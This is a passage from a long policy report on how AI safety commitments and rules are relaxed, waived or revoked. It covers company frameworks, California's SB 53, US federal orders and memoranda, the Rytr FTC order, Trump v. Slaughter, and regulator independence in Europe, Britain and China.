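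The delay shows that a company can slow down without a rule requiring it, even after dropping its promise to pause. It probably put Anthropic at a disadvantage, since rivals could keep training. But Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The people who chose the delay could also end it early, for example if a competitor released a much better model in December, and no outside body could stop them. Amodei's announcement would at least make the reversal obvious.

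### California's duty to publish changes

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has limited developers' freedom to set aside their own safety rules. It applies most fully to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If they change the framework materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

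SB 53 allows a company to weaken its safety framework without any official's approval, and to publish its reasons after the new version is in force. The law mainly prevents secret changes and makes breaking the current framework a violation of state law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

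It is also uncertain which documents the law covers. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under the California law. Material changes to it go to the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI publishes them with reasons within 30 days. The provision on rivals is in the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

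Anthropic had made a similar division in December 2025, when it published a separate compliance framework for California. Anthropic (2026) called its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary when it announced the February rewrite. The company explained why it dropped the promise to pause, but it is unclear whether SB 53 required that explanation. The attorney general could argue that the law covers any published policy on catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls it. If the companies are right that it does not, the law protects their minimum commitments and leaves them free to withdraw the more ambitious ones.

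A company can also relax a rule by interpreting it narrowly. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking. The company's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, before models with that capability are used at large scale inside the company. OpenAI replied that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that can also act on their own for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

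The framework's wording partly supports both sides. The list of required safeguards does not mention autonomy, but the description of the risk beside it does. On OpenAI's reading, nothing had changed, so it did not have to publish a change. A court could decide whether that reading was reasonable, but only the attorney general can bring a case for such a violation. Congress could also prevent California from deciding the question, and a federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 would override some state laws.

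## The United States, 2023 to 2026: AI rules revoked, waived and reopened

State laws such as California's became more important in 2025, when the federal government withdrew several AI rules. It could act quickly because of their legal form. A president can revoke an earlier president's executive order with a signature, and the White House can replace its guidance to agencies just as easily. To repeal an ordinary regulation, an agency must consult the public and give reasons that a court can review. Only Congress can repeal a federal statute.

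### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It mostly instructed federal agencies, but it also imposed a reporting duty on private companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry and demand information from it for national defence. Anyone training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report to the Commerce Department. No publicly known model had reached that threshold at the time. A lower threshold of 10²³ applied to models trained mainly on biological data.

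Companies had to report how they protected a model against theft, who held its weights and how it performed in safety tests, including tests of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. They did not need permission to release the model. Critics in Congress and industry objected that Biden was stretching a law meant for wartime production, and the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order.

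Commerce began demanding reports early in 2024. In September it proposed a regulation to make them quarterly, but had not finished it when President Trump took office on January 20, 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order the same day, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts, and the reporting duty ended with the order. If Commerce had finished the regulation, the duty would have lasted until the department repealed it.

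The revocation did not cancel everything that agencies had done under the order. Three days later, Trump told officials to review those actions and withdraw any that hindered American leadership in AI. The safeguards for the government's own AI systems stayed in force until April. The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute, which it had set up after Biden's order, and later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute's agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary and did not depend on the order.

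Agencies also had to keep publishing yearly inventories of their AI systems. The requirement began with an executive order from Trump's first term, but Congress later wrote it into law, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

Trump argued that Biden's policies burdened companies and slowed innovation. The reporting duty was a modest burden, since it applied to a handful of large companies that were already running many of the tests. When the government ended the duty, it lost its main way to compel developers to disclose what their largest models could do. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, asks developers to voluntarily share some models before release, but the Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline.

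### Waivers for federal agencies

In March 2024, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), which set safeguards for government AI systems that affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to assess a system's likely impact, test it in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team review it. They had until December 1, 2024 to do this or stop using the system.

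An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A waiver might make patients safer if, for example, a veterans' hospital already used AI that found tumours its doctors missed, because switching it off for more tests could lead to deaths. The wording about agency operations is looser, and the officer who applies it works for the agency that wants to use the system and is also responsible for promoting AI there.

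The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memorandum renamed the risky systems "high-impact" and kept the test for waivers almost word for word, but it made it easier for agencies to avoid needing a waiver.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants a waiver | The agency's chief AI officer, who may not delegate the decision | The same |
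| How long a waiver lasts | No fixed limit, but the officer must confirm it every year | The same |
| What the agency publishes | A summary of each waiver, with reasons | The same |
| Extra time to comply | Up to one year if OMB agrees, with no renewal | A new deadline of April 3, 2026 for every agency |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if they are small and short and the chief AI officer certifies them |
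| Who can decide that a use presumed risky is not | The chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment that goes to OMB | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |

Few waivers are on record. In 2024, most agencies asked for extensions instead. By December 16 they had reported 227 AI uses that affected rights or safety, and OMB had granted extensions of up to a year for 206 of them (91 percent), according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. Those extensions would have run out by December 2025, but the 2025 memorandum postponed the original deadline by sixteen months.

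After the new deadline passed, FedScoop, a news site about government technology, contacted 28 agencies. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* described the Energy Department as "one of the only agencies with a waiver in use". The department's chief AI officer had waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. But the department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it does not seem to have needed a waiver.

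An agency needs no waiver if it decides that a system is not high-impact, so the low number of waivers does not mean that agencies met all the safeguards. The 2025 inventory lists 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Under M-25-21, a system is high-impact only if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. If software scores applications for disability benefits and a clerk approves or rejects them, the agency could argue that the clerk's judgment was the principal basis, even when the clerk follows the score in nearly every case.

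Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the wording could serve as a loophole. She would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is easier to determine. But some reclassifications look reasonable. Around the April deadline, the Energy Department removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot products, which are mainly office assistants. The deadline also had some effect, as the Department of Veterans Affairs withdrew four high-impact systems from active use.

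Agencies have been inconsistent in publishing information about their waivers. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) directed agencies to post summaries of their waivers by April 3, 2026. An agency that keeps a system out of its public inventory must still publish how many safeguards it has waived. But the Justice and Homeland Security departments had posted no updated inventories when FedScoop checked in April. The missing information concerned one of the government's most disputed systems, Homeland Security's Mobile Fortify app, which agents use to photograph people and match their faces against a database.

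AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial compilation of OMB's data, counts 445 high-impact systems in the 2025 inventory. For about 71 percent of them, agencies left the questions about safeguards blank. That figure overstates the problem, because agencies had to answer only for fully deployed systems, and a blank does not prove that the agency skipped the safeguard. Still, outsiders cannot use the inventory to tell whether most high-impact systems have been through the required safeguards.

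The administration wanted to remove what it called "bureaucratic bottlenecks" so that agencies could adopt useful AI sooner. It kept most of Biden's safeguards. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, sees this as evidence of broad support for them. Some agencies also added their own limits. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

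### The Rytr order

Orders from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, imposed more formal obligations on companies than OMB's memoranda did on federal agencies. But the FTC released one company from its order after about a year.

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant. In September 2024 the FTC accused it of offering a feature that produced detailed customer reviews with little input from the user. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of them. Rytr settled, and on December 16, 2024 the FTC ordered it to stop offering any service for writing reviews. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

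In July 2025 the White House told the FTC, in its AI Action Plan, to review past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Ferguson was by then chairman. Trump had dismissed the commission's Democrats, and by December only two of the five seats were filled, both by Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). On December 22 the two commissioners set the Rytr order aside. Inside Privacy reports that this was the FTC's first action under the plan.

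The FTC may reopen an order if the facts or the law have changed, or if the public interest requires it. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* relies on the public interest, a ground that gives the commissioners "broad discretion". The FTC must normally send the company its reasons and allow 30 days for an answer, but Rytr consented and gave up that right.

The commissioners found that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law. It did not allege that Rytr knew customers were using the reviews to deceive anyone, or even that anyone had published one. Customers could also use the tool honestly, for example to draft a review and then correct it. Ferguson had argued in 2024 that the FTC's theory would also condemn pencil and printer makers, since someone might use their products to write a false advertisement.

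The 2024 complaint against Rytr did not allege that anyone had published a false review, which was a serious weakness in the case. The comparison with pencils is less convincing because, according to the complaint, Rytr's software, unlike a pencil, added specific product claims that users had not supplied.

The commissioners cited no new evidence about Rytr. The complaint was the same one the 2024 majority had considered sufficient, and the main change was in the commission's membership. This resembles the triage case, in which new Board members approve a system on the same data. Unlike those members, the FTC openly reversed the earlier decision and published legal reasons, so readers can compare the two decisions. A court is unlikely to compare them, because Rytr was the only company bound by the order and wanted it gone.

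### The export rule of January 2025

In the last days of Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department issued a regulation, often called the AI diffusion rule, on exports of advanced AI chips. It divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China, Russia and some others remained largely cut off. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful models, unless the developer had already published them.

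Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced it would rescind the rule and told staff not to enforce it in the meantime. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and imposed burdensome requirements, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). It also said the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

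This was a reasonable concern, since countries that could not buy enough American chips might have turned to Chinese suppliers. But the rule's supporters wanted the limits partly because Chinese companies could obtain chips through third countries, and withdrawing the rule left that problem unsolved. Developers could also keep exporting model weights without the planned licence. Just Security notes that no export restriction had applied to two Anthropic models before the government ordered the company to restrict them in June 2026.

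Although the diffusion rule was a regulation, Commerce could withdraw it almost as easily as Trump had revoked Biden's order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from the usual requirement to consult the public and from the ordinary form of court review. Congress wanted to let the government react quickly to foreign threats, but the exemption also applies when officials loosen controls.

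### Why ordinary regulations are harder to reverse

An agency that wants to repeal an ordinary regulation must publish a proposal, invite comments, answer the important ones and explain its decision. People harmed by the repeal can then challenge the explanation in court.

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1983. Two years earlier, President Reagan's administration had repealed a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Officials reasoned that manufacturers would mostly install belts that drivers could easily detach, so the rule would save few lives. The Court held that the repeal was arbitrary because the agency had not even considered requiring airbags instead. The government issued a new rule in 1984.

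The Court has since clarified that an agency does not have to prove its new policy is better than the old one. But the agency must explain the change, as Judge Korman required in the Plan B case, and give fuller reasons if it now rejects facts it accepted before.

In December 2023 the health department completed a regulation requiring makers of certified health record software to tell hospitals how the software's predictive tools had been developed and tested. Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not affect the regulation. When his administration wanted to drop the requirement, it had to publish a proposal in December 2025 and invite comments, while the regulation remained in force.

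The same procedure makes it slow to introduce a regulation or correct a bad one. The Commerce Department took more than ten months after Biden's order just to propose quarterly reports on large models, and developers released several new generations of them in the meantime. An executive order was faster, but the next president could revoke it on his first day. Even a finished regulation does little if the agency stops enforcing it, because courts rarely order agencies to enforce their rules.

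### The moratorium and the December 2025 order

A president cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty different sets of rules would burden small companies and slow the United States in its competition with China. Opponents replied that Congress was offering no federal protections to replace the state laws. The opponents included 40 state attorneys general and hundreds of state legislators, according to EPIC, a privacy group that also opposed the ban. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

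Supporters tried to add a similar ban to a defence bill later in the year and failed again. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". He told the Justice Department to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome of those laws. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome laws.

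The order did not invalidate any state law, because the government still had to persuade a court or Congress to do that. The order also asked for legislation to create a single national standard. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

### Colorado

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, passed in 2024, would have required companies to take care that AI systems used for decisions such as hiring, lending and school admissions did not discriminate. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. It was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

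The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The law required companies to prevent unintended differences in how their systems affected people of different races or sexes, and the department believed this would push them to discriminate deliberately. The law also exempted systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Brett Shumate, head of the department's Civil Division, added that laws forcing AI models to produce false results threaten national and economic security.

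Suppose a hiring system has learned from a company's past choices and ranks women lower than equally qualified men. Correcting that error makes the system more accurate without favouring either sex. But if the company adjusted the scores until both groups passed at the same rate, it might treat some applicants worse because of their sex. The constitutional objection is stronger against this second way of complying, and no court has yet decided whether it invalidates the law.

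On April 27 Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused enforcement of Colorado's AI law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for the pause, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It requires companies to give people information and certain rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). For the law's first three years, companies will get 60 days to correct a violation before the state takes action, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*.

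It is unclear how much federal pressure contributed. Polis had asked for revisions when he signed the original law in 2024, and legislators postponed it in August 2025, four months before Trump's order, according to LexBlog. Polis had also supported the proposed federal moratorium. Colorado might well have weakened the law anyway, but the lawsuit gave legislators another reason to do so and kept the state from enforcing the old version in the meantime.

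The replacement is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but the pause covers it too, according to LawFuel. Weiser has said he will not enforce the replacement until he has finished writing the detailed rules. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that, as of October 2026, the lawsuit was continuing and Weiser's office had scheduled a hearing on the draft rules for October 26. EPIC thinks the replacement may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot, because it removed many of the provisions at issue. McDermott expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the replacement as well.

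### Minnesota

Minnesota did not agree to pause its law against "nudification", the use of AI to create realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people. The law took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI had sued five days earlier, arguing that the law restricted free speech, and the Justice Department supported the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

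On September 4 a federal judge refused to block the law. The judge relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and found that the company had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. The ruling is a limited victory for the states, because another company could sue sooner and win on the free speech question.

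## Who can dismiss, direct or defund an AI regulator

President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in March 2025, so only Republican commissioners took part when the agency set aside its order against Rytr that December. A government that controls a regulator's membership, instructions and money can often get the decisions it wants without overruling any of them. In June 2026 the Supreme Court removed one of the main legal obstacles to this kind of control in the United States.

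### Trump v. Slaughter

The FTC has five members, who serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The 1914 law that created it let a president remove a commissioner only for neglect of duty or similar failings, the same limit Congress later set for nuclear commissioners. Trump told the Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any such failing.

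Slaughter sued, and a district judge ordered the government to reinstate her. The judge relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), in which the Supreme Court upheld the same law after President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a conservative commissioner. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court reversed the district judge's decision on June 29, holding by six votes to three that the limit on removing FTC commissioners was unconstitutional.

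Chief Justice Roberts began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. One person cannot carry out all the laws, so the president needs subordinates, who use his power. Roberts reasoned that the president can answer to voters for what they do only if he can dismiss them. Roberts argued that the First Congress had accepted this in 1789 and the Court had confirmed it in a 1926 case about a dismissed postmaster.

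*Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision, had avoided this conclusion by treating the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Chief Justice Roberts answered that the FTC executes the law when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties. The majority overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution leaves the question of removal to Congress and the president, who had been creating such agencies together since 1887. She also thought that the agencies' other safeguards would fail without removal protection. A president can defeat a rule on party balance by dismissing everyone from the other party, and a seven-year term means little if the president can end it on any day. Her example was the FTC, which had two members left. She listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission,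 where Trump had already dismissed Commissioner Hanson, among the agencies likely to lose their independence.

Justice Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, shared some of her concern. Congress had given these agencies broad powers to make rules and judge cases, perhaps because it believed that presidents would not control them, but now presidents will. He wrote that a company out of favour might survive an investigation by one agency, but might not also survive a new rule from a second and a prosecution based on the rules of a third. An AI developer could easily face such a combination, since several agencies regulate parts of its business.

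### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stay in office while she fought her dismissal. Trump had tried to remove her over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she could not contest before he acted. Five justices held that Congress may limit a president's power to remove Federal Reserve governors, and that a president must give them notice and a chance to respond first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

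The majority relied on history and saw the Federal Reserve as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress set up in the country's early decades to operate without the president's control. Justice Barrett, dissenting, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings.

An AI regulator would have trouble using this exception, because no similar body existed in the 1790s. The economic argument for an independent central bank would apply much better to an AI regulator, because the commitment problem affects a requirement to test AI models as much as a promise of low inflation. But the Court based the exception on the history of banking, so that argument may not be enough.

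### What Congress could still build

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), an agency that enforces a law against private parties is exercising executive power. If Congress created a five-member commission to license frontier AI models, the president could therefore almost certainly dismiss any commissioner at will.

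Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present, or a larger majority for each decision. If every decision needed four votes, the three members from the president's party could not by themselves license a favoured developer's model. If the president then dismissed the two opposition members, the remaining three could not decide anything until the Senate confirmed replacements.

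When dismissals leave a five-member commission without the four votes it needs to act, the effect on public protection depends on what developers may do in the meantime. If they need a licence before releasing a model, the dismissals only prolong the wait, but if they may release it unless the commission objects, the dismissals disable the only body that could have stopped them. Even with all five members in office, two can block an objection under the four-vote rule. Congress could require four votes to waive a safety rule and only three to enforce one.

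Congress could also separate testing from enforcement. Roberts noted that the Court had earlier distinguished the power to sue from investigative and informative powers, which may simply help Congress make laws. A testing body could perhaps belong to Congress, like the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot dismiss. It could publish evidence that a model was dangerous but not stop its release. After *Slaughter*, an American AI body probably cannot have both power over developers and protection from the president.

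Developers may also find the rules less predictable. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), expects larger swings in policy from one president to the next. A company that thinks the next president will abolish a testing rule has less reason to build the laboratory needed to comply. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Court did not decide whether the ruling affects these agencies' past actions, so companies may challenge older orders issued against them.

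### White House control of rules and spending

Trump had moved to direct the independent agencies more than a year before the ruling. *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Executive Order 14215, Federal Register), which he signed on February 18, 2025, requires them to send significant regulations to the White House for review before publishing them. Presidents had reviewed other agencies' rules this way for decades. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

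Under the order, the White House budget director may also adjust an agency's spending to suit the president's priorities, and may stop it from spending on a particular activity if the law allows. The order also makes the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on every employee.

If the AI commission wanted to require tests before developers use new models inside their own companies, the White House could hold up the regulation, or the attorney general could conclude that the statute covers only models released to the public. The budget director could try to cut the money for testing internal models. Courts could still enforce the statute and Congress's spending decisions, but the commissioners would have to be willing to resist. Before *Slaughter*, they could resist with some confidence that they would keep their jobs.

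A new president could revoke the order on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI, but the ruling will be much harder to undo.

### The testing centre inside the Commerce Department

The United States has no AI commission. Its main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and cannot forbid a release. CAISI's director has no fixed term or protection from removal. Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

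The US government hired and fired one director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

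In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the national cyber director and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally.

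One reasonable argument for the move is that test results are of little use if they arrive after the president has decided. Some people quoted by the Associated Press also thought that a closer connection could bring the centre more prominence and money. But Senator Cruz's sandbox bill would let Kratsios's office overrule agencies that refuse waivers. If Congress passed that bill, the same office would supervise the government's safety testers and decide which companies could skip safety rules.

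Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and it would be hard to show because CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. In August, members of Congress began asking why. ABC News reported that OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

### Europe's two standards of independence

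EU law protects the independence of data protection authorities far better than that of AI supervisors. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The phrase comes from the EU's product safety rules, which many countries enforce through ministry departments. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, demands "complete independence" for data protection authorities and spells out what this means.

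| | Data protection authority under the GDPR | AI authority under article 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Members may not seek or accept them from anybody | No express ban |
| Dismissal | Only for serious misconduct, or if a member no longer meets the conditions for the job | No rule |
| Term of office | At least four years | No rule |
| Money | Enough resources, and a separate public budget | Enough resources, with a report to the Commission every two years |

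The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the requirement of "complete independence" strictly. In a 2010 case against Germany, it held that the mere risk of political influence over an authority's decisions violated the requirement. In 2014 it ruled against Hungary for ending a commissioner's six-year term early, even though Hungary did this by replacing his office with a new one.

In Poland, the lower house of parliament elects the head of the data protection authority for a four-year term, with the upper house's consent. The lower house can dismiss the head only on grounds such as a criminal conviction or permanent illness, and no minister may give the authority orders.

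In April 2020 the Polish government wanted to hold a presidential election entirely by post because of the pandemic. The digital affairs minister gave the post office data on about 30 million voters before parliament had passed the postal voting law. Jan Nowak, the head of the data protection authority, accepted that the post office had a legal basis for getting the data. The governing party's majority had elected him a year earlier. The country's ombudsman challenged the transfer, and in February 2021 a Warsaw court ruled it unlawful.

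No one had to dismiss or instruct Nowak, and he may have read the law differently from the court. Still, the GDPR protects regulators only after politicians have chosen them. The court was a better check in this case, but it ruled seven months after Poland's presidential election.

The Polish government's drafts, published from 2024 on, of a law to apply the AI Act would give most supervision to a new commission that includes other regulators. Article 70 of the Act alone would probably have let the government use a department of the digital ministry instead. If that department found that a hiring system favoured by the minister broke the rules, the minister could not lawfully order it to ignore the evidence. But article 70 would not stop the minister from then moving the department's director to another job.

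The AI Act requires a data protection authority, or an equally independent body, to supervise AI that police and border forces use. A border force's lorry scanner would therefore have a better protected supervisor than software that screens job applicants. General-purpose models have the least independent supervisor, because the AI Office is part of the European Commission and must follow the commissioners' decisions.

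### Ministers and regulators in Britain

Britain has no single AI regulator. Existing bodies apply their own laws to AI, and the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is part of the science ministry. Many British statutes let ministers direct a regulator openly. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, for example, the technology secretary can order the communications regulator, Ofcom, to change a draft code of practice for exceptional reasons such as national security or public safety. The government originally wanted to allow this for any reason of public policy, but narrowed the power after critics objected. Parliament must approve the changed code.

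Ministers can also take over some decisions. In 2008 the business secretary, Peter Mandelson, approved Lloyds TSB's takeover of another bank, HBOS, to protect financial stability, although the Office of Fair Trading had warned that it would harm competition. The public could see that he had made the decision and could compare his reasons with the regulator's.

Rules on dismissal do little to protect a regulator's chair who resigns under pressure. In January 2025, while ministers were pressing regulators to do more for economic growth, the UK government announced that Marcus Bokkerink, chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, was stepping down with more than two years of his term left. It replaced him temporarily with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. The finance minister, Rachel Reeves, said Bokkerink had recognised it was time to make way for someone who shared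 the government's strategic direction.

When Bokkerink was dismissed as chair, the authority was examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. In March 2025 it decided that it could not investigate the partnership under merger law. It had reached the same conclusion about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024, while Bokkerink was still chair, so his dismissal may not explain the decision. In October 2025 the authority gave itself the power to impose special rules on Google and Apple, so it evidently remained interested in large technology companies under the new chair. Other regulators may still have taken the dismissal as a warning.

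### China

In China, AI oversight is hardly separate from the political leadership. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which reviews chatbots before companies may offer them to the public, is also the office of a Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping. The leadership doesn't need a formal override because it can change the agency's decisions by issuing new instructions.

This does not make the regulator lenient towards companies, and it can revise its position. In 2023 it softened its draft rules on generative AI within three months, after companies and scholars criticised them. But if its experts judged a model unsafe and the leadership wanted it released, outsiders would probably not learn of the disagreement.

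### Whether legal independence changes what regulators do

In *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2002), Fabrizio Gilardi scored European regulators' statutes for independence from 0 to 1, using questions such as who can dismiss the head and who controls the budget. Regulators of utilities and other markets tended to score higher than those dealing with social matters such as food safety. Gilardi attributed this difference to the commitment problem, which is governments' need to convince investors that they will keep their promises.

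The index measures only what the law provides, and it gives equal weight to five groups of questions. A commission that lost all its removal protection would therefore score less than 0.1 lower, although Justice Sotomayor would say that it had lost nearly everything. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop later used a statistical model to estimate how well each legal provision indicates a regulator's overall independence, instead of weighting the groups equally.

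In *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007), Martino Maggetti compared 16 Western European regulators to see which combinations of conditions went with independence in their daily work. Legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Older agencies were more independent in practice, as were those in close contact with foreign regulators and those in countries where many political actors had to agree before anything changed. The sample is small, and officials may exaggerate their own independence.

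Hanretty and Koop's *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013) used a larger sample and was more encouraging. It found that regulators with stronger legal protection were also more independent in practice, judged by how often their heads left office early or after a change of government. But this measure counts a loyal head whom nobody needs to dismiss as independent, so it would have missed the problem in Poland.

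In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016), Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik studied more than 700 appointments in 16 West European countries and found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to be appointed where the regulator had more legal independence. A government that cannot give a regulator orders has more reason to appoint someone who will do what it wants without being told.

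Together, these studies suggest that legal protection helps officials stay in office, but that governments respond by choosing them more carefully. None of the studies can fully separate the effect of a law from the attitudes of the government that passed it, since politicians who respect regulators may also write stronger protections. None covers AI regulators, which are too new, or measures whether independence made a product safer.

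### The case for political control

Regulators make choices that science cannot settle. The Board in the triage example can estimate how many children with sepsis the system will miss, but deciding how many missed cases are acceptable in return for shorter queues is a moral and political judgement. Voters can remove a health minister who gets that wrong, but not the Board. Roberts also argued that agencies protected from the president often come under the influence of Congress instead, so making an agency independent of one group of politicians may only give another group more power.

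Germany made a similar argument in the 2010 data protection case, saying that democracy required officials to follow a government that answers to parliament. The European court disagreed, because parliament could still appoint the authority's leaders, define its powers and demand reports, and judges could review its decisions. This reasoning works better for an authority with a narrow task than for one like the FTC, which enforces some 80 statutes and decides for itself what many of them mean.

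The democratic argument is strongest for general rules and weakest for findings about a particular system. An election may be a good reason to change the highest acceptable rate of missed sepsis cases, but it doesn't affect how many cases a system misses. Parliament or a minister could therefore publish the limit and leave the Board to decide whether a system meets it.

Accountability also depends on voters knowing who made a decision. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that sharing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Secret control over a regulator has the same effect. If the White House changed CAISI's conclusion about a model and nobody published the original, voters could not hold the president responsible for the change.

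## Security orders against AI developers in the United States, February to October 2026

In 2026 the US government began using restrictive overrides against Anthropic, a leading AI developer. The Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain in March, and in June the Commerce Department ordered it to deny foreigners access to its two newest models. The United States has no AI regulator to make such decisions, so cabinet secretaries made them under laws that Congress wrote to deal with sabotaged equipment and exports. The White House also set up a "voluntary" review of new models, but it has shown the rules to only some of the companies.

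### The dispute over permitted uses

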